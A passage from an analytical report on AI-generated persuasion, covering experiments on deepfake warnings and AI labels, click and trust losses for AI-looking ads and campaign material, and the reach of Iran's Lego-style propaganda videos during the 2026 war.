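The results from Hameleers's team are some evidence against the idea that viewers treat a known fake as fair comment, like a cartoon that exaggerates something true. If they did, the damage should be greatest among people who already dislike the politician and think the caricature apt, but the largest losses were among the politicians' own supporters. This is not conclusive, because opponents had little room to think worse of them. But the speeches also contradicted what Pelosi and Buma were known to stand for, which makes them poor caricatures, and John Carter had no record to caricature.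 Fair comment more plausibly explains the effect of content that is not presented as real.

A simpler possibility is that many viewers who call a video fake are not certain. Suppose a viewer rates a politician at 60 out of 100, would lower that to 20 if the video were genuine, and is 80% sure that it is fake. A rating that allows for the doubt would be

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52,

a fall of 8 points with no error in reasoning. Lingering doubt could explain much of what Clark and Lewandowsky found, given how many of their viewers may have been unsure. It can't easily explain why fact-checks increased disbelief in the Pelosi and Buma videos without helping their reputations, or why a second viewing hurt Pelosi without making the video more credible.

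For the real politicians, the most likely cause is an unpleasant association. Viewers who watch a politician say something repellent react badly even if they know the clip is fake, and the reaction wears off within days. This is an inference, because the researchers measured what viewers believed and how they rated the politicians, but didn't test the link between the two.

### What follows for labelling rules

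The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that two American bills from 2023 would have imposed similar duties, but Congress didn't pass them. Such rules can help people learn where content came from, but the experiments give little reason to expect that knowing this will make people harder to persuade, especially when the text is well argued.

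A label meant to stop people believing a false claim should say that the claim is false. Altay and Gilardi recommend this because their "false" label worked several times better than an AI label and did not lower belief in true headlines. An AI label also penalises accurate articles that AI helped to write, as well as human work that a platform labels by mistake.

Mistaken warnings do more harm with video. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on the genuine recording of Carter's confession, the share of viewers who found him guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Politicians caught on camera could exploit this by calling the footage fake. In the same experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist also made the genuine recording less damaging, but it didn't make viewers significantly more likely to call it a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against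 using such reminders at all.

Labels can still be useful. A specific one-sentence warning removed about half or more of a deepfake's effect in the 2023 experiment. Labels may also help people decide what to read or watch, or slow the spread of some content, though Gallegos and colleagues tested neither effect. But labels probably work less well outside these experiments. Spearing's team showed its warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while a small tag in a busy feed is easy to miss. Covert operators also have good reason to leave the label off, so platforms would have to identify their content first.

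Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or banning harmful deepfakes. They show that a warning is not enough, but they did not compare it with removal, which does not help people who have already seen the video.

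## What does a sender lose when its imagery looks AI-made?

Senders whose imagery looks AI-made usually lose some clicks and trust, but there is little evidence that they end up worse off than if they had posted nothing. They can lose trust even when the message works, since an AI-labelled argument persuades about as well as an unlabelled one. The largest studies come from commercial advertising, where companies can count clicks.

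### Being AI-made and looking AI-made

In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied ads that the company Taboola placed on news sites in the summer of 2023. Taboola had begun offering advertisers a free tool that generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. The ads carried no AI label.

Advertisers who try AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared AI-generated and human-made pictures only among ads that the same advertiser had launched on the same day, in the same campaign, for the same product. When one ad in a matched set stopped running, they stopped counting clicks on the rest, so that successful ads didn't get extra time. The final sample had 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers. Within the sets, AI pictures attracted about as many clicks as human-made ones.

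The researchers then asked five online workers to rate each picture on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The workers judged 47% of the AI pictures definitely or likely human-made, and 25% of the human-made pictures definitely or likely AI-generated. Because they made so many mistakes in both directions, the effect of being AI-made can be separated from the effect of looking AI-made. The table gives the average share of showings that led to a click.

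| Picture | Rated human-made or unsure | Rated AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Pictures that looked AI-made did worse whoever had made them. These averages mix different campaigns, however, so the comparison within sets is more reliable. It gives results in log odds, which convert easily here because click rates are so low. Among pictures that looked definitely human-made, AI ones drew about a third more clicks than human ones:

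e^0.287 ≈ 1.33.

An AI picture that looked definitely AI-made drew about half as many clicks as an AI picture that looked definitely human-made:

e^(−0.174 − 0.518) ≈ 0.50.

AI and human pictures tied overall because the average AI picture fell near the middle of the scale, where the gain and the loss roughly cancel out.

Nobody randomised how artificial the pictures looked, so a garish picture might look AI-made and also put people off for other reasons. Adjusting for features such as colour, sharpness and the size of faces hardly changed the loss in clicks, but software can't measure everything that makes a picture unappealing. The people who saw the ads were also not the ones who rated the pictures, and they may never have wondered about AI. Exner and colleagues found a loss only in clicks. Among ads meant to sell something, they found no significant link between looking AI-made and the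 share of clicks that led to a purchase.

It is less clear what makes a picture look AI-made. In the 2025 version of the study, raters associated strong colours with AI, and large faces and attractive composition with human-made pictures. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), a later summary of the same project, lists attractiveness as a sign of AI instead. Both versions report the same main result. Image models have improved a great deal since Stable Diffusion 2, but pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they seem, according to the Technical University of Munich, where two of the researchers work.

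### What a label costs an advertiser

A label tells viewers directly that AI was used, so researchers don't have to guess what viewers noticed. In a laboratory experiment and a field test on Google's banner ad network, Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and colleagues compared ads made by human experts, the same ads edited by AI, and ads created entirely by AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the ads created entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than the human-made ads, while the AI-edited ads did no better than the originals.

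With an AI label, clicks fell 31.5% below those for unlabelled human ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. That comparison understates the cost of the label itself. If the labelled ads were of the kind that had gained 19%, the label cost them

1 − (0.685 ÷ 1.19) ≈ 42% of their clicks.

People in the experiments also rated the same images lower when they knew AI had made them, so poor image quality can't be the whole reason.

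In both field studies, AI pictures did at least as well as human-made ones as long as people didn't recognise them as AI-made. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes another campaign in which AI pictures did better than human-made ones.

AI-generated video ads did worse than professional ones in Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), a study with Syracuse University. The researchers used an AI model to infer the brief behind each of ten professional ads and write a new shot list, from which OpenAI's Sora 2 generated a video. They then showed the 20 ads to 3,000 Americans. Only 25% of those who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, yet the human ads scored 14% higher on an index of short-term sales impact and 17% higher on an index of long-term brand strength. Since so few people recognized the AI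 ads, the most likely reason for the gap is that viewers found them less entertaining and less distinctive. The AI ads also had no human creative input beyond the brief, so the study compares professional agencies with nearly unaided AI.

### Candidates who use AI in their ads

An advertiser wants a click or a sale, but a candidate also needs to be trusted. In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested how AI labels affect that trust. They showed about a thousand people ads by invented candidates for county office. Some ads carried the label Florida requires, which says generative AI was used to help make the video. Others carried Michigan's, which says the video has been manipulated and shows things that did not happen. The rest had no label.

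Viewers rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried an AI label, and were more willing to report the ads, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Brennen told the radio programme Marketplace that the effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). People gave lower ratings to candidates of their own party and those with no stated party, but not to candidates of the other party. Brennen thinks ratings of the other party's candidates were already too low to fall much further.

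Viewers of attack ads without a label rated the attacker and the target about equally. When the ads carried a label, the attacker's ratings fell below the target's, which stayed the same.

This is hard to interpret as a reaction to AI because the Michigan label doesn't mention AI, and viewers who saw it tended to assume ordinary video editing. They may have been punishing a candidate for faking footage, which they would presumably do whatever technology was used.

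A later test avoided some of this uncertainty by putting the same label on an ad that contained no AI. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of an ad for an imaginary mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without a notice that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and recorded their reactions as they watched. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval dropped sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Many people missed the notice when it was in small type.

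This is good evidence that the notice can do damage even when the picture has no flaws, though this notice also contains the word "manipulated". The association represents consultants who make such ads and who may prefer fewer labelling rules.

### Whether voters punish a party

Real parties seem to lose less than invented candidates. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke began by asking 1,199 Americans in April 2024 which uses of AI break campaign norms. The table shows the share who rated each use above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

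| Use of AI by a campaign | Saw it as a norm violation |
|---|---|
| Faking grassroots support on social media | 69.9% |
| Deepfakes that flatter the candidate | 68.8% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | 68.3% |
| Automated conversations with supporters | 63.6% |
| Optimising ads | 57.8% |
| Harmless deepfakes | 57.1% |
| Writing | 55.1% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 47.8% |

The researchers then tested whether this disapproval hurts the party responsible. In June 2024, they told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive AI use by a Democratic candidate, and others about the same conduct by a Republican. A control group read nothing. People saw the deception as a norm violation, even when their own party was responsible. But the party's ratings did not fall significantly among its supporters, its opponents or independents, and further tests ruled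 out a substantial fall.

Several things could explain the contrast with the New York University experiment. Viewers there knew only what they learned about the candidates from the ads, so a label could strongly affect their impression. Americans already have firm opinions of the two main parties, and one candidate's conduct is a small part of what they know about either. Jungherr and colleagues also gave people a description of AI use, while Brennen's team showed them an ad. A real but little-known candidate might lose more than a party does, but neither experiment tested one.

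In a more recent experiment, the sender did lose trust. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read that a campaign on the other side of that issue wanted to talk to them, through either a human or an AI chatbot. The campaign's stated aim was either to inform them or to change their minds.

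Using AI worsened ratings of the organisation behind the campaign by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.48 in Britain. Openly trying to persuade people worsened them less, by 0.38 and 0.40 points. But AI didn't make participants any less willing to take part in the conversation.

The organisation lost trust but the parties did not, possibly because the organisation had no name and no loyal supporters among the participants. The experiment was about chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence on imagery.

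### AI pictures in the news

Many covert operations pose as news outlets, so an experiment with a news site is especially relevant to them. For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matching AI image, each shown with or without a line stating its source. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's newsletter. The researchers asked whether the picture was AI-generated only after participants had made that choice.

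| Picture | Wanted the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, credited | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, even when they had seen the real photograph, and they rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy. This belief predicted demand much better than the AI image or the label did, neither of which made a significant difference.

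Adena and colleagues also report that the AI image increased demand by about 10 points among people who misjudged the picture's origin and reduced it by about as much among those who judged correctly. Both results measure the same gap again, between people who think a picture is AI-made and people who think it is real. Among those who judged correctly, people shown the AI image thought it was AI-made and people shown the photograph thought it was real. Among those who misjudged, these beliefs were swapped, so the effect has the opposite sign.

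The gap itself may run either way. Suspecting the picture may have put people off the site, but people who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect its picture. The randomised groups can't settle this, because the label changed too few minds. Compared with the credited photograph, the labelled AI image raised the share of people who thought the picture was AI by 8.7 points. If that belief really reduced demand by 10 points, demand in the whole group would fall by only

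0.087 × 10 ≈ 0.9 points,

and the experiment could not reliably detect average effects smaller than about 5.5 points. There is some randomised evidence of harm to the site's reputation, though. Participants who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet's quality significantly lower than those who saw the credited photograph.

### Which losses amount to a backfire

Almost all of these losses are penalties. The advertising studies compare AI-looking ads with other ads, and an ad that gets fewer clicks than another still attracts more than no ad would. People may even choose AI ads as often as human ones when they know which are AI. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose AI ads over human ones 59.1% of the time. The share was still 50.3% after the researchers allowed for a clear bias against ads that people recognised as AI.

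Brennen's team called the result for attack ads a "backfire effect", but they compared labelled ads with unlabelled ones and had no group that saw no ad. The label clearly hurt the attacker. The labelled ad as a whole plausibly did too, because voters who saw it preferred the target, while voters who had seen no ad would have had little reason to prefer either invented candidate.

The party experiment did have a group that read nothing, so it could have detected a backfire on the sender. It found none.

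The closest evidence of a backfire comes from the experiment with AI images of climate disasters. People who suspected AI were less willing to make sacrifices than people who read the same appeal without a picture, so the image may have weakened the appeal for them. But this result is about the message rather than the sender, and it doesn't show that the appeal with the image did worse than no appeal at all.

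### Why people mark the sender down

One explanation is that viewers infer low effort. Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, who study advertising at the University of Mississippi, say viewers sense that a company has taken a "shortcut". In the university's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026), they contrast two Coca-Cola campaigns. People liked a 2023 tool that let fans make their own art with the company's logo, which would have been impractical without AI, but many mocked a 2025 Christmas commercial that human animators could have made.

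The contrast fits the explanation, but the campaigns differed in many other ways, including that one invited people to take part. Better evidence comes from text, where an AI label stopped hurting headlines once readers learned that a journalist had been involved. That suggests people object more to the lack of human work than to the use of AI. One participant in the newsletter experiment assumed from the label under the picture that AI had written the whole article. None of these image studies measured how much effort people thought the sender had made, so the explanation is plausible but largely untested for imagery.

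Viewers may instead infer an intent to deceive. The survey of campaign norms partly supports this. On average, 67% of respondents saw the five deceptive uses as norm violations, but about 56% said the same of the ten other uses. The attack-ad result also fits, since viewers who think an accusation is fake have reason to blame the accuser. But Brennen's team didn't ask viewers what they thought the candidate had intended, and the labels with the word "manipulated" strongly implied an intent to deceive.

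Perceived norm violation has the most direct evidence. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked participants whether this kind of outreach is "not how campaigns should operate". AI increased agreement more than an open intention to persuade did, but the intention to persuade made people feel more strongly that the campaign threatened their freedom to decide. People therefore seem to object to AI and to open persuasion for different reasons. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, that are consistent with their finding. Disclosing AI use reduced trust by making the work seem less legitimate, even among people who already suspected AI.

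Norms don't explain everything, because people who said deceptive AI use violated them didn't lower their rating of the party. A person who dislikes something for any reason may also tick both "illegitimate" and "untrustworthy", since the words are close in meaning.

Visual errors, such as a hand with seven fingers, probably contribute to the loss in some cases, since they could distract viewers from the claim or make them uneasy. Lee's team found that AI-edited ads looked less realistic and that this reduced people's intention to buy. But viewers can react worse even when errors aren't the reason. People rated identical images lower when they knew AI had made them, and approval fell for a campaign ad that contained no AI. Ipsos rejected AI videos with deformed figures or awkward eating before its test, and the remaining ones still did worse than the human-made ads. None of these researchers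 tested the distraction theory directly by checking whether viewers who notice an error remember less of the message's claim.

The broadest explanation is that many people dislike AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful, novel and meaningful when they were labeled as AI-made. The paintings broke no political norms, and those labeled as AI-made had no extra visual errors, so neither factor explains the lower ratings, although people may have assumed that less effort went into them.

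Attitudes to AI also predict how much a political sender loses. In the chatbot experiment, each additional point on a seven-point scale of how risky people consider AI increased the sender's loss by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.17 in Britain. If the American relationship is a straight line, the loss would disappear among people who see almost no risk:

0.55 − (5.15 − 1) × 0.13 ≈ 0.01.

Here 5.15 is the average American's score and 1 is the lowest possible. Few people score that low, so this is an extrapolation. Still, it suggests that the penalty depends on the audience and could shrink as people get used to AI. Magee expects this to happen, as it did with computer-generated effects in films.

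People's accounts of their own reactions are a poor guide to what a sender loses. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that most viewers in the Ipsos study who learned an ad was AI-generated said it didn't affect their trust in the brand, but Lee's field test found a large drop in clicks. Findings also differ on who objects most. The political consultants found that labels reduced trust more among people less familiar with technology. But in two surveys of about 1,000 Americans each, Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people more familiar with technology were less tolerant of synthetic campaign material. Both findings could hold, because someone who objects to the practice in general may not be startled by a label.

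### Covert and named senders

A covert operator can discard a distrusted persona, but may still lose attention. An invented news site needs clicks, as a shop does, so the click results apply to it more directly than the results on trust. If it wants readers to return, it also has to look like a competent outlet, and the newsletter experiment suggests that a visible AI picture makes that slightly harder. Commercial ads are an imperfect guide, however. People see them as interruptions, while followers of a partisan account may click on a picture because they like what it stands for.

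None of these experiments measured how much a government or company loses when investigators trace a persona back to it, or whether using AI increases that loss. Using fake journalists is already deceptive, so the AI pictures may add little to the scandal.

The New York University experiment suggests that a campaign posting under its own name loses mostly among its own side. That matters because, according to Brennen, political ads do little to change which candidate people choose but can help raise money and get supporters to vote. Opponents can also make an issue of the imagery. Before the 2026 US midterms, Democrats presented Republicans' heavy use of AI ads as a sign that the party couldn't be trusted, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). The party experiment gives reason to doubt that this argument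 sways many partisans, though its participants read a single description rather than months of criticism.

No study has tested this directly for governments. A government addressing its own supporters may be protected, as American parties seem to be. A government addressing a foreign public is closer to the unnamed organisation in the chatbot experiment, which disagreed with its audience and lost about half a point. That comparison doesn't hold if the public's opinion of the government is already too low to fall further.

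Some of the harm falls on people who had nothing to do with the imagery. When Jungherr and colleagues told Americans about deceptive AI use in campaigns, support for halting AI development rose from 29% to 38%, while ratings of the parties stayed the same. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a particular candidate. In Christoffersen's surveys, people who thought they had seen more synthetic campaign material had less confidence in election results, although distrustful people may also be quicker to assume that material is synthetic. A candidate who hopes to govern has some reason to worry about that loss of confidence, but it would be a success for a foreign operation that wants people to doubt their elections.

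## When does openly artificial propaganda win an audience?

Openly artificial propaganda seems to win an audience when it is funny, borrows a familiar style and mocks someone the audience already dislikes. The best-known example is a series of Lego-style videos that Explosive Media, an Iranian studio, made during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States. The videos were obviously not real footage, yet they drew tens of millions of views in a month, so looking AI-made doesn't have to keep people away. It is much less clear which features attracted viewers, or whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

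### The Lego videos

The fullest account is Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), by a unit of the Canadian foreign ministry that tracks foreign influence campaigns. Explosive Media, the subject of the report, opened its Telegram and Instagram accounts in June 2025, during an earlier war. It made one-minute videos in Farsi with human presenters, but few people watched them or responded. On March 7, 2026, a week into the new war, it switched to AI-generated videos in English with Lego-style figures.

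Most of the new videos have a rap soundtrack. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes one in which an angry plastic Donald Trump plays dice in a casino and sinks into a pile of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, while the word "loser" keeps appearing. The NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* describes another in which Trump fidgets as missiles fly towards their targets. One missile is labelled "For Flight 655", after the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988.

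Global Affairs Canada estimates that at least 83 million people saw one of the videos in March 2026, and that the true number was probably about 200 million, because platforms kept removing copies. TikTok accounted for the most views. Only 4.38% of views came from accounts in Iran or Russia. The analysts conclude that Iranian and Russian state media helped launch the first video but did little to keep the series popular. They think the series was likely the most widely viewed foreign influence operation of 2026 up to that point.

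The studio has fewer than ten staff and can make a two-minute video in about a day, according to Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026). It calls itself independent, but one of its leaders has acknowledged that the Iranian government is a "customer". The Canadian analysts also link it to Saeed Jalili, who represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's national security council. Their main evidence is that a presenter in more than 20 of the Farsi videos strongly resembles a member of Jalili's 2024 campaign team. Jalili's Telegram account had promoted that team member.

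### How solid the audience figures are

Global Affairs Canada gives 83 million as the number of "users" in one place and as the number of "total views" in another. If the figure counts views and the average viewer watched five times, the audience was about 17 million people. The analysts also don't explain how they arrived at 200 million.

The 4.38% figure may understate how much state media helped. The analysts' breakdown by platform covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but they saw state media promoting the first video on X. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, the reporters note that Iranian and Russian state media accounts on X regularly share the videos with millions of followers. If the total leaves out X, it also leaves out much of this promotion.

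The BBC, CNN and the *New York Times* covered the videos, and the British channel GB News posted one on TikTok, where it drew many views. Small Wars Journal judges that the coverage, which often treated the videos as a novelty, almost certainly brought them more attention. Some people may therefore have watched because they were curious about a government at war using toy figures, and a second campaign of the same kind would be less novel.

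The figure of a billion views that often appears alongside the Lego videos mostly concerns other material. Global Affairs Canada attributes the views to Iran's wider AI-driven operations, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. But ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) attributes them to two networks of about 20 X accounts each, and ISD found no firm evidence that a state was behind either. The networks shared some Lego clips, but also false rumours and realistic AI footage of captured American soldiers. ISD concludes that the campaign aimed to amuse people rather than deceive them, which is hard to reconcile with the unlabelled fake footage.

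### What caused the jump in views

Explosive Media switched from Farsi to English and from human presenters to animated figures, added rap, and began to address people outside Iran, all at the same time. After the first videos did well, it also opened accounts on TikTok and several other platforms. Any of these changes could have increased its audience, and English alone made the videos understandable to far more people.

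The war was also different. The Farsi videos had covered a war too, but that was not enough to make them popular. The 2026 war, however, began with American strikes that killed Iran's leader. *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran* (Lange, 2026) reports that about nine in ten Americans had heard of the strikes within two days. Demand for anything about Iran was probably far higher than before.

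Explosive Media's Telegram channel offers a better comparison because it still carries Farsi videos of both kinds, some with Lego-style figures and some with human presenters. If the animated videos drew more views in the same weeks, language, platform and the war could not explain the difference. Global Affairs Canada doesn't report view counts for each type.

It attributes the videos' success to humour, citing an article in The Conversation, and to Lego's worldwide familiarity, citing an opinion piece by 404 Media (2026). Both explanations are plausible, but neither commentator tested theirs on viewers.

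### Whether the videos changed opinions

No published poll or experiment appears to have compared people who saw the Lego videos with similar people who didn't. In a story carried by PBS, the Associated Press reported that the videos had millions of views but that their influence was unclear.

General polls on the war give only a rough idea. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on March 1, before the first English video, 27% of Americans approved of the strikes, 43% disapproved and 29% were unsure. By March 20–23, Guskin (2026), in *Most Americans oppose military action in Iran*, reports, 35% approved and 61% disapproved. Approval and disapproval both rose because fewer people were unsure. Among people with an opinion, the share who approved hardly changed:

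27 ÷ (27 + 43) ≈ 39% before, and 35 ÷ (35 + 61) ≈ 36% after.

Chance, a change in wording or three weeks of war could easily account for that difference. YouGov (2026) found 32% support for the war in mid-April, little changed from a month earlier. Support might have risen without the videos, so these figures can't rule out an effect. But opponents of the strikes already outnumbered supporters before the first Lego video appeared in English.

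Iran may have gained more in other countries, but nobody seems to have measured opinion of the videos there. According to Small Wars Journal, American embassies in Bahrain, Indonesia and Azerbaijan reportedly sent cables urging Washington to do more to counter Iranian messaging. The cables suggest that diplomats were worried, but they don't show that the public was persuaded.

### The White House's war videos

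Commentators often contrast the Lego videos with those the White House posted about the same war. 404 Media argues that Iran spoke to the American public as a whole, while the White House spoke only to Trump's most devoted followers. In the same article, Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy compares the White House videos to private jokes that keep a group together.

The contrast is a poor test of AI imagery, because many of the White House videos weren't AI-generated. Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026) reports that these videos combined real footage of strikes with clips from films and video games, and that experts thought they were aimed mainly at young men. The Daily Beast reports that officials boasted of more than 3 billion impressions in four days, which is the White House's own count of how often the videos were shown.

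The recorded objections were about taste, specifically that the videos made entertainment out of war. The Washington Examiner's *White House's bombastic Iran war media blitz breaks from precedent, shocking critics* reports that the actor Ben Stiller asked the White House to remove a clip from his film *Tropic Thunder* because "War is not a movie". Connor Crehan, an Iraq War veteran and podcast host, told the Daily Herald that some fellow veterans who strongly supported the military disliked the campaign for the same reason.

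### Who enjoys Trump's AI posts

Pollsters have measured reactions to AI videos and images that Trump posted. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,091 Americans three of the videos. In one, Trump drops sewage on protesters from a fighter jet; in another, police arrest Barack Obama; the third shows a golden statue of Trump in a rebuilt Gaza.

| Video | All adults: approve / disapprove of the post | Republicans: approve / disapprove |
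|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 19% / 70% | 42% / 43% |
| Obama's arrest | 21% / 69% | 48% / 38% |
| Gaza | 20% / 66% | 45% / 35% |

Republicans most often chose the word "funny" to describe the jet video (43%), while majorities of Democrats and independents chose negative words. Yet the video had spread further among Democrats, half of whom had watched it before the poll, compared with 30% of Republicans.

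The poll can't show how much of the disapproval was due to AI. Respondents disapproved of AI-made online videos in general by 62% to 23%, but 53% also considered Trump's social media posts usually or always inappropriate. The poll had no comparison group that saw the same joke as a drawing, or saw nothing.

An image from April 2026 helps separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the content. Trump posted a picture of himself in a white robe, with light coming from one hand and the other on a sick man's forehead. It was gone from his account the next morning, and he later said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. Axios' *Poll* (2026) describes a Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos poll of 2,560 adults in which 87% of respondents and 79% of Republicans reacted negatively to the image. The Angus Reid Institute's *Roiling the religious right* (2026) reports a lower figure, 68%, but its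 question asked whether the post was just a joke or went too far. Only half of the supporters of Trump's MAGA movement took it as a joke.

Roughly twice as many Republicans objected to this image as to the earlier videos. The pollsters asked different questions, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. All four posts were openly artificial and came from the same sender, so the use of AI is unlikely to explain it either. The obvious explanation is religious offence. In the Ipsos poll, 69% also disliked a prayer for violent action that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave at the Pentagon, with no AI involved. New Lines suggests instead that the Jesus image was too literal and left supporters nothing to imagine, but the jet video was no less literal.

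Even this image may have done Trump little harm overall. About nine in ten white evangelical Protestants disliked it, but around seven in ten still approved of his performance as president. That fits the experiment in which voters condemned deceptive AI use without rating the party responsible any lower. But a single poll can't show whether his approval would have been higher without the post.

### Why makers choose to be obvious

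Some political image-makers choose to use AI openly. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections for *Generative Propaganda*, which has the same title as the DCWeekly study. In Taiwan they spoke to people who fight disinformation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make AI content.

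Most of the fact-checkers and journalists had expected a wave of deceptive videos, but they saw relatively few, along with many other uses of AI. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was friendly. They used the word "deepfake" only for hostile portrayals that hid the use of AI.

| | AI obvious | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
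| **Flattering** | "Soft fakes", such as a clip with the Indian prime minister's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's permission |
| **Hostile** | "Deep roasts", such as a Bollywood scene with opposition leaders' faces on actors lamenting their failures | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

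The Indian consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real. He believes people who grasp the message "do not care whether the image is real". Daepp and colleagues agree that propaganda was no less persuasive when its use of AI was obvious.

That conclusion rests on what makers and experts believe, because the researchers didn't interview audiences. Consultants also have an interest in believing that their work succeeds. The Indian creators had reasons other than persuasion to be open. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused an outcry. Another creator feared losing clients if they caught him deceiving people.

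In Taiwan, the larger worry was distortion, Daepp and colleagues' term for drowning out some stories and amplifying others. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared it to an attack that floods a website with so many requests that nobody can use it. Distortion doesn't require a fake event or even a false statement, but it can still involve deception, as when operators pass off AI paraphrases of one message as the views of many people.

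### How a cartoon differs from a failed photograph

A realistic fake, such as the footage of captured American soldiers, is presented as evidence, so a viewer who spots a flaw has caught the sender in a deception. The video of a plastic Trump sinking into the Epstein files uses exaggeration to make an accusation, as a newspaper cartoon does. It isn't meant as proof, so viewers who realise that AI made it haven't uncovered anything the sender was hiding.

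If viewers lose trust in senders mainly because they infer an intent to deceive, a cartoon should reduce trust much less. But if they lose trust because they dislike AI or have contempt for low-effort work, an AI-generated cartoon would still reduce it. Human animators could have drawn the Lego videos, and viewers might have liked them even more.

Philosophers have described how openly artificial propaganda could work without fooling anyone. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coined the title term for AI slop that serves as propaganda. Alfano and Klincewicz apply it to the Lego videos and Trump's jet video in an article republished by Asia Times. They argue, without audience data, that the videos express feelings and create associations, such as one between Trump and Satan, and that they work best on distracted people who see them repeatedly. In experiments, deepfakes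 that viewers knew were fake harmed politicians' reputations, possibly by association, but most of the damage faded within a week.

The word "slopaganda" covers a wide range of material, and Alfano and Klincewicz say some of it does mislead people. The word doesn't quite fit the Lego videos, because slop implies careless work and commentators often remark on how polished the videos are.

Content can be openly artificial because of its style or its subject. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined search results on TikTok and Instagram, including those for the hashtags #trump and #zelensky. Most of the AI satire of political leaders looked photographic but showed impossible scenes, such as leaders as toddlers. Viewers can tell at a glance that a Lego figure is artificial, but they have to know that a photographic scene is impossible to recognise it as fake. Few people would believe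 a video of Trump bombing protesters with sewage, but a realistic video of a former president's arrest could fool someone who sees it without context.

An openly artificial video can also make a false claim or come from a hidden source. The Lego videos accuse Israel of controlling the American government, and Explosive Media denies any link to the Iranian state. In April 2026 YouTube removed the studio's channel under its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, though the videos were obviously artificial.

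### Four possible conditions

The cases suggest that visible artificiality does a sender little harm when the propaganda is open caricature, uses humour, reaches an audience that already agrees or takes a familiar cultural form. All four conditions are hypotheses, because nobody has varied them separately.

The case for open caricature is the clearest, since it removes the suspicion of fakery. But caricature can't be enough by itself, because the Jesus image fooled nobody and still offended most of Trump's own voters.

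Humour could widen the audience. An article from The Conversation, republished by Newswav as *Iran's AI memes are reaching people who don't follow the news*, argues that the Lego videos used humour to reach people with little interest in politics. In the YouGov poll, about as many people called the jet video funny as approved of it, both among all adults (21% and 19%) and among Republicans (43% and 42%). But people may laugh because they already agree, in which case humour widens the audience less than it seems to.

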